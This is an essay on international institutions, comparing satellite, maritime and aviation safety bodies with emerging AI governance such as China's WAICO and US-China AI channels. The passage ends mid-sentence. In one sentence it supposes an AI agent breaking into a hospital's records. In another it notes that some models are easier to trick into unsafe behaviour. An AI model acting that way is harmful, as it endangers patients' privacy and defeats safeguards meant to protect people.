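Intelsat's single-system rule protected a business, so its end is weak evidence about rules meant to prevent harm. Inmarsat, the satellite organisation for ships, is a fairer comparison because its member governments used it both to sell telephone calls and to carry distress calls. In 1999 they handed the business to a private company. The distress service continued, and governments have since opened it to an American and a Chinese competitor.

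### Why the talks went through the UN's shipping agency

Before satellites, a ship in mid-ocean depended on long-range radio. An expert panel at the UN shipping agency (renamed the International Maritime Organization, or IMO, in 1982) found that the radio channels were crowded and would fill up before the end of the 1970s. It also found delays, poor signals and gaps in coverage (Menon, 1977, *The International Maritime Satellite Organization*). One of the agency's subcommittees had reported in 1967 that satellites could give ships in trouble a reliable way to raise the alarm, help rescuers find them and carry more weather warnings. According to IMSO (2026), the treaty body that now supervises the distress satellites, governments wanted above all to make shipping safer.

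The agency set up the panel in March 1972, and the panel had drafted a treaty by September 1974. More than forty countries sent delegations to the conference that followed, which adopted the Inmarsat convention in London on 3 September 1976.

The United States had kept the Intelsat talks away from the UN for fear of Soviet delay. Shipping was different because the Soviet Union already belonged to the UN's maritime agency and had one of the world's largest merchant fleets. A maritime network also needed foreign customers. Menon counts 32 countries with ships of 10,000 tons or more, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, China and both German states.

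The United States could have gone ahead alone, and for a while it did. According to Comsat's *Viewpoint*, a Comsat subsidiary opened its own system, Marisat, in 1976, with the US Navy and commercial ships as customers. But Congress's *Public Law 95-564* (1978) allowed Comsat to join another maritime system only until Inmarsat began work. Inmarsat took over Marisat's commercial capacity on 1 February 1982.

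Almost ten years passed between the panel's first meeting and that date, whereas Early Bird flew less than three years after the 1962 Act. Including the rival probably caused some of the delay. But the delay did less harm than it otherwise would have, because ships could buy satellite calls from Marisat in the meantime.

### What the United States gave up

An annex to the United Nations' *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1979) lists the forty opening shares. The United States had 17, Britain 12, the Soviet Union 11, Norway 9.5 and Japan 8.45. The shares add up to 101.45, so the true percentages were slightly lower, at 16.8 for the United States and 10.8 for the Soviet Union.

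The Soviet share was far above the half a percent offered in Intelsat, probably in large part because Inmarsat counted traffic differently. Its members agreed that shares would later be based on use of the satellites, with half of each call credited to the ship's flag country and half to the country on land. A call from a Soviet freighter to an office in Tokyo would count equally toward the Soviet and Japanese shares. This suited countries with big fleets. However, countries that registered many foreign-owned ships but had little traffic on land could apply for a much smaller share. Liberia, with an enormous registered fleet, started with 0.1 percent.

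| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1971 | Inmarsat, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening US share | 61 percent | Set by use | About 17 percent |
| Most votes one member could cast | No limit | 40 percent | 25 percent, with one exception |
| Could the US block a major decision alone? | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979 for technical work | Inmarsat's own director general |
| States that could join | Members of the ITU | Members of the ITU | All states |

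The exception let a member cast more than 25 percent of the votes if it offered its excess shares to the others and nobody wanted them. Substantive decisions by the Council, which ran the organisation, needed a majority of its 22 representatives, holding two-thirds of the votes. The United States and Britain initially held 29 percent between them, less than the third they needed to block a decision. By the mid-1980s the United States had 23 percent and the Soviet Union 14, according to Downing. They could block a decision only by voting together.

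The United States also dropped the idea of a single system. A member that planned a competing network had to notify Inmarsat, which could reply only with a non-binding recommendation. The rule exempted national security networks and any that existed before the treaty took effect.

The United States did keep Comsat as its representative, while the Soviet Union sent a state enterprise. It also kept the Assembly, where each state had one vote, mostly limited to advising the Council on policy. At the conference, the American delegate had said that giving the Assembly full power over policy "would introduce considerable uncertainty". The Egyptian delegate did not want "a rich man's club". The treaty reserved four Council seats for members that the Assembly would elect by region, taking into account the interests of developing countries.

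The Soviet Union got a good deal in Inmarsat. Byelorussia and Ukraine joined as separate states, so Moscow had in effect three votes in the Assembly, while the three shared a single investment stake. East Germany was also listed as a shareholder, and open membership removed Moscow's complaint about Intelsat. In 1983 the Soviet Union completed its own ground station at Odessa and offered to launch an Inmarsat satellite for about $24 million, against $28 million from its American competitor and $30 million from its French one. Moscow could bid because the treaty required open international tenders.

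In return it accepted weighted voting, which it had denounced in Intelsat. It had apparently objected less to the principle than to its own tiny share of the votes.

The treaty could take effect only after states with 95 percent of the shares had joined. At first, any of the five largest investors, including both superpowers, could have prevented this by staying out. The negotiators limited the risk by letting the others take over unclaimed shares after two years, and by cancelling the treaty if it had not taken effect within three. The United States signed in February 1979 and the Soviet Union accepted the treaty in March. It took effect on 16 July, seven weeks before it would have lapsed. By then 28 states had joined, including India, Egypt and China, which had joined three days earlier.

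Inmarsat was therefore inclusive from the start, which Intelsat never was during the Cold War. But it is weaker evidence that a leader can write the rules for others, because the United States negotiated Inmarsat's rules in a UN agency and gave up much of its control to get them.

### How a call for help travels

The 1976 treaty named better distress communications as one of Inmarsat's purposes but did not require ships to use them. That requirement came from another treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). In 1988 its members agreed to create the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which they phased in between 1992 and February 1999. Planners had already assigned Inmarsat a vital role in the system by 1985, according to *INMARSAT* (1985), an article in the journal *Space Policy*.

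When a cargo ship catches fire a thousand miles from land, an officer presses the distress button on the satellite terminal, which sends the ship's identity and position in a message that takes priority over ordinary traffic. The satellite relays it to an earth station on the coast, which passes it to a rescue coordination centre, usually run by a coastguard or navy. The duty officer there tries to contact the ship, then sends a message to all ships within a chosen area around it. Their terminals pick it up automatically. Captains who can help must do so, and the rescue centre may also send aircraft or its own vessels.

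SOLAS requires this equipment on passenger ships and on cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage or more when they make international voyages. The exact list depends on how far from the coast a ship sails. Each ship must be able to send an alert in at least two independent ways, in case one fails. The International Hydrographic Organization's *Proposal on the Revised Draft Interim BDMSS SafetyLink Service Manual* (2024) also quotes the rule that every ship at sea "shall maintain a radio watch" for safety and rescue broadcasts in its area. The organization helps to coordinate those warnings.

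One of the backup methods, a network of satellites called Cospas-Sarsat that detect emergency beacons, came from a more direct collaboration between the superpowers. Agencies from the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and France built it during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Downing reports that it had helped save two hundred lives by the end of July 1984. Ships now carry a beacon that floats free and starts transmitting if they sink.

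### What privatisation left in place

By the 1990s Inmarsat faced the same pressure as Intelsat. The United States wanted to end the treaty organisations' privileges, although the American company Comsat was Inmarsat's largest investor, with 23 percent according to GAO (1996), the investigative office of the US Congress. On 24 September 1998 Inmarsat's Assembly adopted a plan to privatise the business by April 1999, as the law firm WilmerHale reported. The plan would limit any owner of the new company to 15 percent, but SpaceDaily (1998) reported that Comsat could keep its 22 percent.

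The company took over on 15 April 1999, ten weeks after the distress system became fully compulsory. Shared ownership, weighted voting and the consultation over competing systems all ended. A small treaty organisation remained, the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), whose main job was to make sure the company kept carrying distress calls.

IMSO oversees satellite distress services through a contract with each provider, called the Public Services Agreement (IMSO, 2024). One provider, Inmarsat, has changed owners several times, and its distress service continued after the American satellite operator Viasat bought it in 2023.

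The contract was probably weaker at first than it sounds. The strongest penalty would have been to stop accepting Inmarsat's terminals as a way for ships to meet their treaty duty. But SOLAS named Inmarsat, and no other satellite company offered an approved service, so the penalty would have left ships worse off than the company's failures would. The company also had a commercial reason to comply, since its place in the treaty brought it customers. The first twenty years after privatisation are therefore better evidence of how a safety duty fares when it suits the supplier than of IMSO's strength.

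Russia, which had inherited the second-largest stake, did not accept the treaty changes that allowed privatisation. Nikonorov's *Legal Details of the International Organization INMARSAT* lists four sets of amendments, from 1994, 1998, 2006 and 2008, that neither Russia nor Belarus signed. Under the 1976 treaty, an amendment binds every member once two-thirds of the states, together holding two-thirds of the investment, accept it. The 1998 amendments took effect this way in 2001, and Russia remained a member.

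### An American and a Chinese supplier

In 2006 IMO's safety committee decided that IMSO should supervise any future satellite company in the distress system. The first applicant was Iridium, an American company whose low-orbiting satellites cover the whole planet, including the polar regions that Inmarsat's geostationary satellites cannot reach. Its evaluation started in 2013, according to Riviera's *IMO recognises GMDSS and ship positioning satellites*. In May 2018 the committee recognised Iridium on a proposal from the United States, a decision PortNews described as the end of a decades-long monopoly. IMSO certified in December 2019 that Iridium had met the requirements, and the company received its authorisation the next month.

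At the same session in May 2018, the committee received China's application for the message service of BeiDou, its satellite navigation system.

| | Iridium | BeiDou message service |
|---|---|---|
| Government that proposed it | United States | China |
| Start of the process | 2013 | May 2018 |
| Recognition by IMO | May 2018 | November 2022 |
| Area served | Worldwide | East Asia and nearby seas |

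China's system had to pass the same kind of evaluation. IMO invited IMSO to assess it. Riviera's *NCSR 9 sub-committee revised guidance and performance standards* reports that an IMO subcommittee accepted it as a regional service, subject to open technical questions, and that IMSO had yet to visit the Chinese facilities. In *Resolution MSC.529(106)* (2022), IMO's Maritime Safety Committee recorded its confidence that the Chinese operator would stay in business and noted that the operator was ready to sign IMSO's agreement. Recognition took about four and a half years, slightly less than Iridium's.

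The committee adopted the resolution on 7 November 2022, a month after the United States announced broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The two governments accepted common rules for another technology despite their rivalry over chips.

Chinese satellites got a limited role, though. ITU's *Resolution 365 (WRC-23)* (2023) restricts the service to an area between 75 and 135 degrees east and between 10 and 55 degrees north, and applies the radio rules provisionally. China also had work to finish before the service could start. According to IHO's *Proposal on the Consideration of BDMSS SafetyLink Service Manual* (2023), it had promised, among other things, to settle questions about the manual for safety broadcasts. A year later the manual was still an interim draft. Iridium's safety broadcasts were also not yet fully working more than a year after its authorisation, according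 to DNV GL (2021), which inspects and classifies ships. The delays affected both providers and look technical.

The legal basis for IMSO's authority over the newcomers is unsettled. IMSO's published convention covers any recognised provider, but Nikonorov lists the 2006 and 2008 amendments as never having taken effect. This matters less in practice because a company must sign IMSO's contract to enter the distress system, whatever its government has ratified.

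### Aviation, where the Soviet Union came late

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) grew out of a conference that the United States convened in Chicago in November 1944, when it had by far the strongest aircraft industry and airlines. More than fifty governments attended. The Soviet Union was due to attend but withdrew just before the start, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland.

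The conference covered commercial and technical questions. The Americans wanted airlines to be free to fly international routes with few restrictions, and the British wanted an authority to share out the traffic. Governments could not agree, and most rejected a separate treaty that opened up the routes. Even the United States left that treaty in 1946, and pairs of countries settled routes and fares between themselves. The technical talks were much more successful. Governments agreed to write common standards for aircraft, crews and air traffic control, and to accept one another's certificates that met the minimum standards. Each state has one vote in ICAO's Assembly.

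The Soviet Union joined in November 1970, 26 years after the conference. By then its airline, Aeroflot, was flying to many Western cities, including New York from 1968, under agreements with individual governments. Those flights probably made common standards more useful to Moscow, but they also show that it could reach foreign airports without joining.

Aviation shows the difference between safety and commercial rules more clearly than Inmarsat does. The same leader proposed both at the same conference, and the safety standards spread worldwide while the commercial rules barely got started. The other members could wait decades for the Soviet Union to join because an unsafe Soviet aircraft over Siberia put nobody in Canada at risk. Few governments would be as willing to wait for a rival to accept rules on atomic bombs.

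### Four explanations

Perhaps these rules lasted because every member gained when the others complied. A sinking ship needs a ship nearby to hear its call. If four ships are within reach and each has an even chance of carrying a working receiver, the chance that at least one hears the call is 15 in 16. If nine ships in ten carry one, it rises to 9,999 in 10,000. Wide compliance is therefore very valuable, but the last few ships to comply add almost nothing to anyone else's safety, and their owners may be tempted to save the money. The rule still holds partly because the same equipment lets an owner's own crew call for help.

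Mutual benefit is not enough to make a rule last, however. Intelsat's members also gained when the others stayed in the single system, and the rule still failed. They had much more to gain by leaving than shipowners have by breaking a safety rule, because a competitor to Intelsat could take the profitable routes, whereas a shipowner who leaves out a distress terminal saves only a small part of the cost of running a ship.

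Compliance was also easy to see. An inspector can test a terminal in port, and a satellite network that fails cuts off its customers at once. IMO requires a recognised network to be available 99.9 percent of the time, or down for less than nine hours a year, and IMSO can measure that. But a competing communications satellite is at least as visible as a ship's radio, and Intelsat's rule still did not last. Inspectors can also miss important problems. Most alerts in the distress system have been false alarms, many of them from crews who did not know their equipment, and tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions often switch off their tracking signals.

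The third explanation is that those who break the rules lose access to ports or airports. This explanation is stronger than the first two, because any country with a harbour can act without waiting for a vote. Its inspectors may detain a ship until the owner repairs the fault, and they apply the same standard to ships from countries outside the treaty. In aviation, the United States has since 1992 checked whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards, and it stops airlines from adding routes if their governments do not. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. Intelsat's Assembly had no comparable penalty to use against separate systems.

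Countries were late to use access as an enforcement tool, though, and it works unevenly. Fourteen European maritime authorities began coordinated port inspections in 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany. The American airline checks followed the crash of a Colombian airliner near New York in 1990. Owners can still register ships in lax countries and avoid strict ports. The penalty also depends on a few rich countries whose markets everyone wants to reach, so a sceptic like Krasner could fairly argue that the rules still rely on power.

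The last explanation, that safety rules survive because they do not depend on one supplier, is too simple to fit the record well. For about two decades, Inmarsat was the only approved satellite network for ships, and SOLAS mentioned it by name until amendments took effect in January 2020. Ships could also send alerts by other means, including long-range radio and beacons, so the duty could have survived the loss of Inmarsat, though this was never tested.

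It seems to have mattered more that the supplier did not control the rule. IMO wrote the duty to carry equipment, port inspectors enforced it, and Inmarsat sold a service that ships could use to comply. Inmarsat's owners could therefore privatise it without rewriting SOLAS. Intelsat's single-system rule was in Intelsat's own treaty, so it weakened as soon as the members wanted different things.

IMO could also change its rule quickly. Under the 1974 version of SOLAS, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless a large minority of members objects. The amendments that replaced Inmarsat's name with a general term took effect in under two years. Amendments to Inmarsat's own treaty, by contrast, had to be accepted by two-thirds of its members. Nikonorov lists changes agreed in 1989 that took effect in 1997, and changes agreed in 1994 that never did. A safety rule that nobody can update may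 stay on paper but stop being useful, so IMO's rule lasted partly because it was easy to revise.

### Where the safety rules are weaker than they look

Disasters prompted many of these rules. The first SOLAS convention came in 1914, two years after the *Titanic* sank with about 1,500 deaths while the radio operator on a nearby ship was asleep. Governments then agreed on a continuous radio watch. Few governments wanted to abolish the rule once a disaster had made its purpose clear, which may explain its survival at least as well as its design does.

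The leader also never turned against the safety rules that survived. The United States pressed for the privatisation of Inmarsat but wanted the distress service to continue. Intelsat's commercial rule did not survive once the leader wanted to end it, and these cases therefore cannot show whether a safety rule would survive the same opposition.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the nearest thing to a test. The US regulator had certified the design, but two of the airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and many other countries followed before the United States did on 13 March. Europe's regulator then ran its own review before letting it fly again. Other governments had accepted the leader's certificates for decades, but they could still enforce the shared goal of safety when the leader's own checks failed, because each controlled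 its own airspace and didn't need American permission.

Military security has been a harder limit on safety rules. In September 1983, almost thirteen years after the Soviet Union joined ICAO, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The following May, ICAO's Assembly, with Soviet participation, adopted an amendment barring states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In July 2014 a Russian-made missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. ICAO's Council found in 2025 that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under the convention. Russia rejected the finding, and the Council had no way to make it comply.

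## Whether the United States wants such a body and whether China would join

A leading state wanted the maritime and aviation rules, and its rivals eventually accepted them. The leader in AI, the United States, has opposed global AI rules since early 2025, while China, its closest competitor, has founded an organisation that any state can join. The roles have partly switched since 1964, when the leader in satellites proposed an inclusive body and its rival declined to join.

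### What Washington wanted in 1961 and what it wants now

The Kennedy administration shared its satellite system partly for prestige and to gain influence in countries just leaving colonial rule. The Trump administration also wants influence abroad, but expects to get it through exports. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, it proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and directed officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

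An American government would gain less from a shared system now than it did in the 1960s. In 1964 no American company could connect a satellite call to Lagos unless the Nigerian government allowed an earth station to be built. Today an American company can sell a chatbot there over the existing internet, without a treaty. Congress was also designing a new company in 1962, so sharing the system disappointed AT&T but did little harm to other existing American firms. An AI safety body would restrict companies that already earn billions of dollars from the technology.

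China has taken over the Kennedy administration's argument that sharing wins friends. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that China's new organisation, WAICO, answered the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

### The case for keeping free hands

American officials have explained their opposition several times. Vice President JD Vance told governments at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement, which China signed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. He preferred to rely on sovereign nations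 and cooperation between their leaders.

Opponents of an international body argue that voters can remove a government that regulates badly but cannot remove an international body. They also argue that such a body would adapt more slowly than the technology changes, and that states that are behind could use it to hold back the leader.

The administration has applied the principle even to a body that only writes reports. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel that will review research on AI's risks and benefits every year. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

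President Trump took the same position with foreign leaders on 19 November 2026. Bloomberg reported him as saying that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He announced an understanding with Xi about guardrails the same day, so he seems to see no conflict between opposing regulation and making a deal with China.

Some people who want the United States to lead think this policy defeats that goal. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the country that sets the standards gives its companies an advantage in world markets. Chinese regulators tell developers which data they may train on, what a model may produce and which reviews a service must pass before release. If developing countries copy those rules, Chinese firms will find it easy to sell there and American firms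 will face extra costs. Wong and Fedasiuk therefore want Washington to join and shape multilateral talks, even though they suspect that China's engagement has been mostly for show.

That is a good argument for attending the meetings, but a much weaker one for accepting a rule that would bind American laboratories, because the benefit Wong and Fedasiuk describe comes from writing rules for other countries' markets.

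### Where Washington does cooperate

The administration has been quite willing to make international agreements about the supply of AI hardware. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the minerals, chips, energy and computing that AI depends on. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first signatories, and India joined in February 2026. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

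These agreements concern who makes and receives the components, so they set no safety norms in the sense used here. But they fit Krasner's observation that strong states accept common rules where they need other countries' help, and the United States needs that help with advanced chips.

The United States also belongs to a narrower technical body. In November 2024, under President Biden, it hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The institutes are government offices that test AI models and research better ways to test them. The ten founding members were the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. In a pilot exercise, several members ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method changed the results. This work is useful because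 a common safety threshold would mean little if two governments could test the same model and get different scores.

The network cannot require a company to hand over a model or a government to act on a bad result, which is probably why it survived a change of president. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both new names dropped the word "safety", but the joint work continued. OpenAI's proposal for American-led standards would build on these institutes.

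China is not a member. Chinese research institutions formed their own association for AI safety and development in February 2025, which acts as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

### How China built WAICO

The Chinese government proposed a world AI organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international service. On the same day it issued an action plan that called AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

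For almost a year, no other country publicly announced that it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of those represented had not signed.

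Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more governments that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than the two groups combined.

India stayed out, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its early partners in the BRICS group, all signed. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, suggests that Pakistan's membership was one reason, since Pakistan relies heavily on Chinese weapons. The known signatories include no member of the G7 or the European Union, and none of the nine countries that MacAskill proposes as founders of an international AGI project.

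#### What the agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, gives the most detailed account of the agreement. Article 2 sets four purposes: making AI available to everyone, building an open and non-discriminatory environment for it, narrowing the gap between countries that have it and those that do not, and dealing jointly with its risks. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, training people, supporting open-source development, and aligning governance rules and technical standards. The listed functions do not include licensing models, inspecting laboratories or limiting training.

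A Council of all members makes the decisions. It needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and must first try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The figures assume that everyone present votes. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members and that one vote could carry a decision among three, but this is true only if one of those present abstains.

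China has one vote and no veto, so at a full meeting of 38 members it would need twelve others to block a proposal. Until 1973, the United States could block any major Intelsat decision alone. As a founder with so little formal power, China has to rely on persuasion or on what it provides.

Its contribution will matter a good deal, because the agreement allows several sources of funding. Members pay annual dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which groups countries into classes, including one for the poorest. Other governments, companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. The organisation can also earn revenue from its projects. Members' votes do not depend on how much they contribute.

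The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Magliveras worries that this low number could leave the organisation operating with a handful of members if the other signatories are slow to ratify. China's legislature approved the agreement in early November, and the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify, according to a Xinhua report by 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The agreement then needed two more ratifications. A member can leave with one year's notice.

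#### What members receive

Xi promised training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings. Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies lists these offers in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), and thinks the organisation mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries. In November China's foreign ministry still described the organisation's focus as practical cooperation and building the abilities of countries in the Global South.

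The offer responds to a real complaint. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), in China's state newspaper 经济日报 (*Economic Daily*), argues that developing countries are seriously under-represented in decisions about AI. At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern the technology. Developing countries could have made much the same complaint about the first satellite talks.

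Critics see another purpose in the organisation. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that it can make China's approach to controlling information seem normal, and that members may then promote that approach in more influential bodies. He points out that institutions shape practice by training officials and bringing governments together, even when their written principles are vague. His argument is plausible, but the organisation has hardly begun work, and its members include democracies with their own views, such as Brazil and South Africa.

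### How far WAICO resembles Intersputnik

Both organisations came from the leader's main rival, promised equal votes, and appealed to countries that felt left out. Cuba, Laos and Vietnam joined both.

| | Intersputnik | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to signature | April 1967 to November 1971 | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| First signatories | 9, all communist | 29, in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe |
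| Headquarters | Moscow | Shanghai |
| Voting | One vote each; two-thirds if unanimity fails | One vote each; two-thirds of those voting if consensus fails |
| What the sponsor offered | Free use of Soviet satellites, then leased channels | Training, cooperation centres and weather warnings |
| The leader's own body | Intelsat, with 83 members by 1972 | None open to all states |

The strongest similarity is in the voting rules. The Soviet Union gave up little by accepting equal votes because it controlled the satellites. China likewise gives up little by holding one vote in 38, since a vote in the Council cannot compel a Chinese laboratory to do anything.

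The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. Intersputnik was a response to Intelsat, which already worked and had far more members. WAICO has no such competitor, since the network of institutes is small and technical and the supply-chain agreements are for selected partners. A poor country that wants a seat in an AI organisation can choose between the UN, which has produced little that is binding, and WAICO in Shanghai. WAICO's membership is therefore closer to what Intelsat's was meant to be.

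Chinese companies also already release capable AI models that anyone can download and adapt, whereas Moscow for years had no satellite service that could reach most of the countries it was courting. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing in the CEIAS collection, thinks Beijing wants these models to become the global default, especially where cost matters more than a small gain in performance.

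However, while Moscow could have switched off a satellite channel, Beijing cannot take back a Chinese model that a Kenyan ministry runs on its own computers. This makes the offer safer to accept, but it also means WAICO cannot easily enforce a safety rule by withdrawing the technology. Blablová expects standards to spread more through the models and the equipment around them than through documents. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so the world would benefit if WAICO encouraged stricter testing.

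The two systems may also overlap more than the satellite organisations did in their first decade. Kenya was a founding member of the network of safety institutes, and Magliveras lists it among the signatories in Shanghai. It is the sort of country Tran calls a technological swing state, and it could carry a testing method from one body to the other, though it is unclear whether a single small institute has the staff and influence to do that.

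### What Washington and Beijing have agreed directly

The two governments had discussed AI before 2026. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They made the agreement in public statements rather than a treaty, so either side could easily abandon it. But neither had to give up anything it was using, and each would suffer if the other broke it.

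Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After the Washington summit in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they would also discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and had scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November. The article describes the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement as light on details. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

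According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They had not yet decided what counts as an incident.

The AI channel can be compared to the hot line, whose 1971 agreement set out what each superpower would build. For the AI channel to work the same way, the two governments would have to decide which offices answer, how quickly, and what they must report. Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company and running on rented servers in a third country breaks into an American hospital's records. The channel would let an American official call Beijing to ask whether it was an attack or an accident, but a useful answer would depend on whether the company had kept records, whether the Chinese government could get them, and whether both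 sides were willing to admit a mistake.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November went less far. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 20 November, a Chinese spokesperson called a joint document by all the Asia-Pacific leaders the most important outcome of China's year as host (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2026*, 2026). Emerging technologies are one of the document's eight themes.

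The channel rests on parallel announcements, and the guardrails rest on a president's description of a conversation, so either government could drop both without breaking a treaty. Still, the Soviet Union accepted the hot line long before it accepted any American-led organisation, and by that precedent an incident channel is a normal place to begin.

### Would China join a body that the United States led?

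The Soviet Union refused a tiny share of Intelsat but accepted a large one in Inmarsat, which suggests that China's decision on joining would depend on the terms it was offered.

China's record is more encouraging than the Soviet one. It joined Inmarsat at the start and later accepted an international review of BeiDou. In 2001, after fifteen years of negotiation, it joined the World Trade Organization, which the United States had done more than anyone else to design. China joined for the trade, even though its terms were stricter than those many earlier members had accepted. In 2024, China and the United States supported each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly.

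The trade case also shows what can go wrong after a rival joins. Successive American governments complained that China was not keeping to the spirit of the rules and that the organisation's judges were exceeding their powers. The United States then blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few to hear a case. China's membership did not lock in the rules, and it may have made the United States less willing to accept them.

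On this evidence, China would almost certainly refuse to join MacAskill's project because of its American majority. The kind of forum Altman proposed would be easier for China to accept, especially since Lehane has spoken of Chinese membership. But China would probably want to help write the first standards, and it now has its own organisation where it can write them without needing permission.

Whether China would join also depends on the rules. Beijing could object to a limit on training much as Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan. Testing for dangerous abilities before release should be easier to accept, because Chinese developers already have to go through registration and review before they offer a service to the public.

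The two governments define a safe model differently. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a benchmark from a Chinese government think tank whose "content safety" category covers politically sensitive subjects such as territorial sovereignty and historical questions. No American government could agree to a standard that included these. A common standard would have to cover harms that both governments would recognise, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and leave political content to each country.

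### Two organisations and a telephone line

Whether these separate arrangements can share safety rules depends on the rule. Incident reporting needs the least agreement. Washington and Beijing could agree on a form and a deadline through their channel, and WAICO and the network of institutes could each recommend that form to their members. Neither side would have to join the other's organisation, just as neither had to for the hot line.

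Shared tests would be harder, because two organisations could easily adopt different ones. If each developed its own test for whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a company's model could pass one and fail the other, and the company would naturally advertise the one it passed. American and Chinese experts could prevent this through a committee they already sit on, the AI standards committee run by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. In 2023 it published a standard for how companies manage AI, which is voluntary and covers a company's procedures more than its models' abilities. But the committee could also write a testing standard for both WAICO and the network to use, and neither would have to defer to the other.

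A limit on training or deployment is not achievable for now. Neither organisation has the power to set one, and the Trump administration objects to the idea. A bilateral agreement could in theory set a limit without either organisation, but each government would need to check what the other's laboratories were doing, and an incident channel does not allow that.

The maritime distress system has an American and a Chinese supplier under one set of rules because both countries belong to the International Maritime Organization, which writes the rules. AI has no equivalent body. The nearest candidate is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that held its first session in July 2026, but Magliveras expects neither it nor the scientific panel to produce binding law. He thinks WAICO could fill the gap if it wrote rules that the UN then had to take into account. China would then be writing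 rules and inviting the United States to accept them later, and the American objections to Chinese influence suggest that the United States would refuse.

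## Whether access to AI can be exchanged for safety commitments

States that would rather not accept a safety rule need a reason to, and the usual suggestion is access to the technology itself. Altman's forum would supply countries that followed its rules, and MacAskill's project would offer cheap models to states that refrained from dangerous training. Both are forms of access for compliance, an arrangement in which members receive a technology on condition that they follow its rules. It could lock in safety norms only if five things were true:

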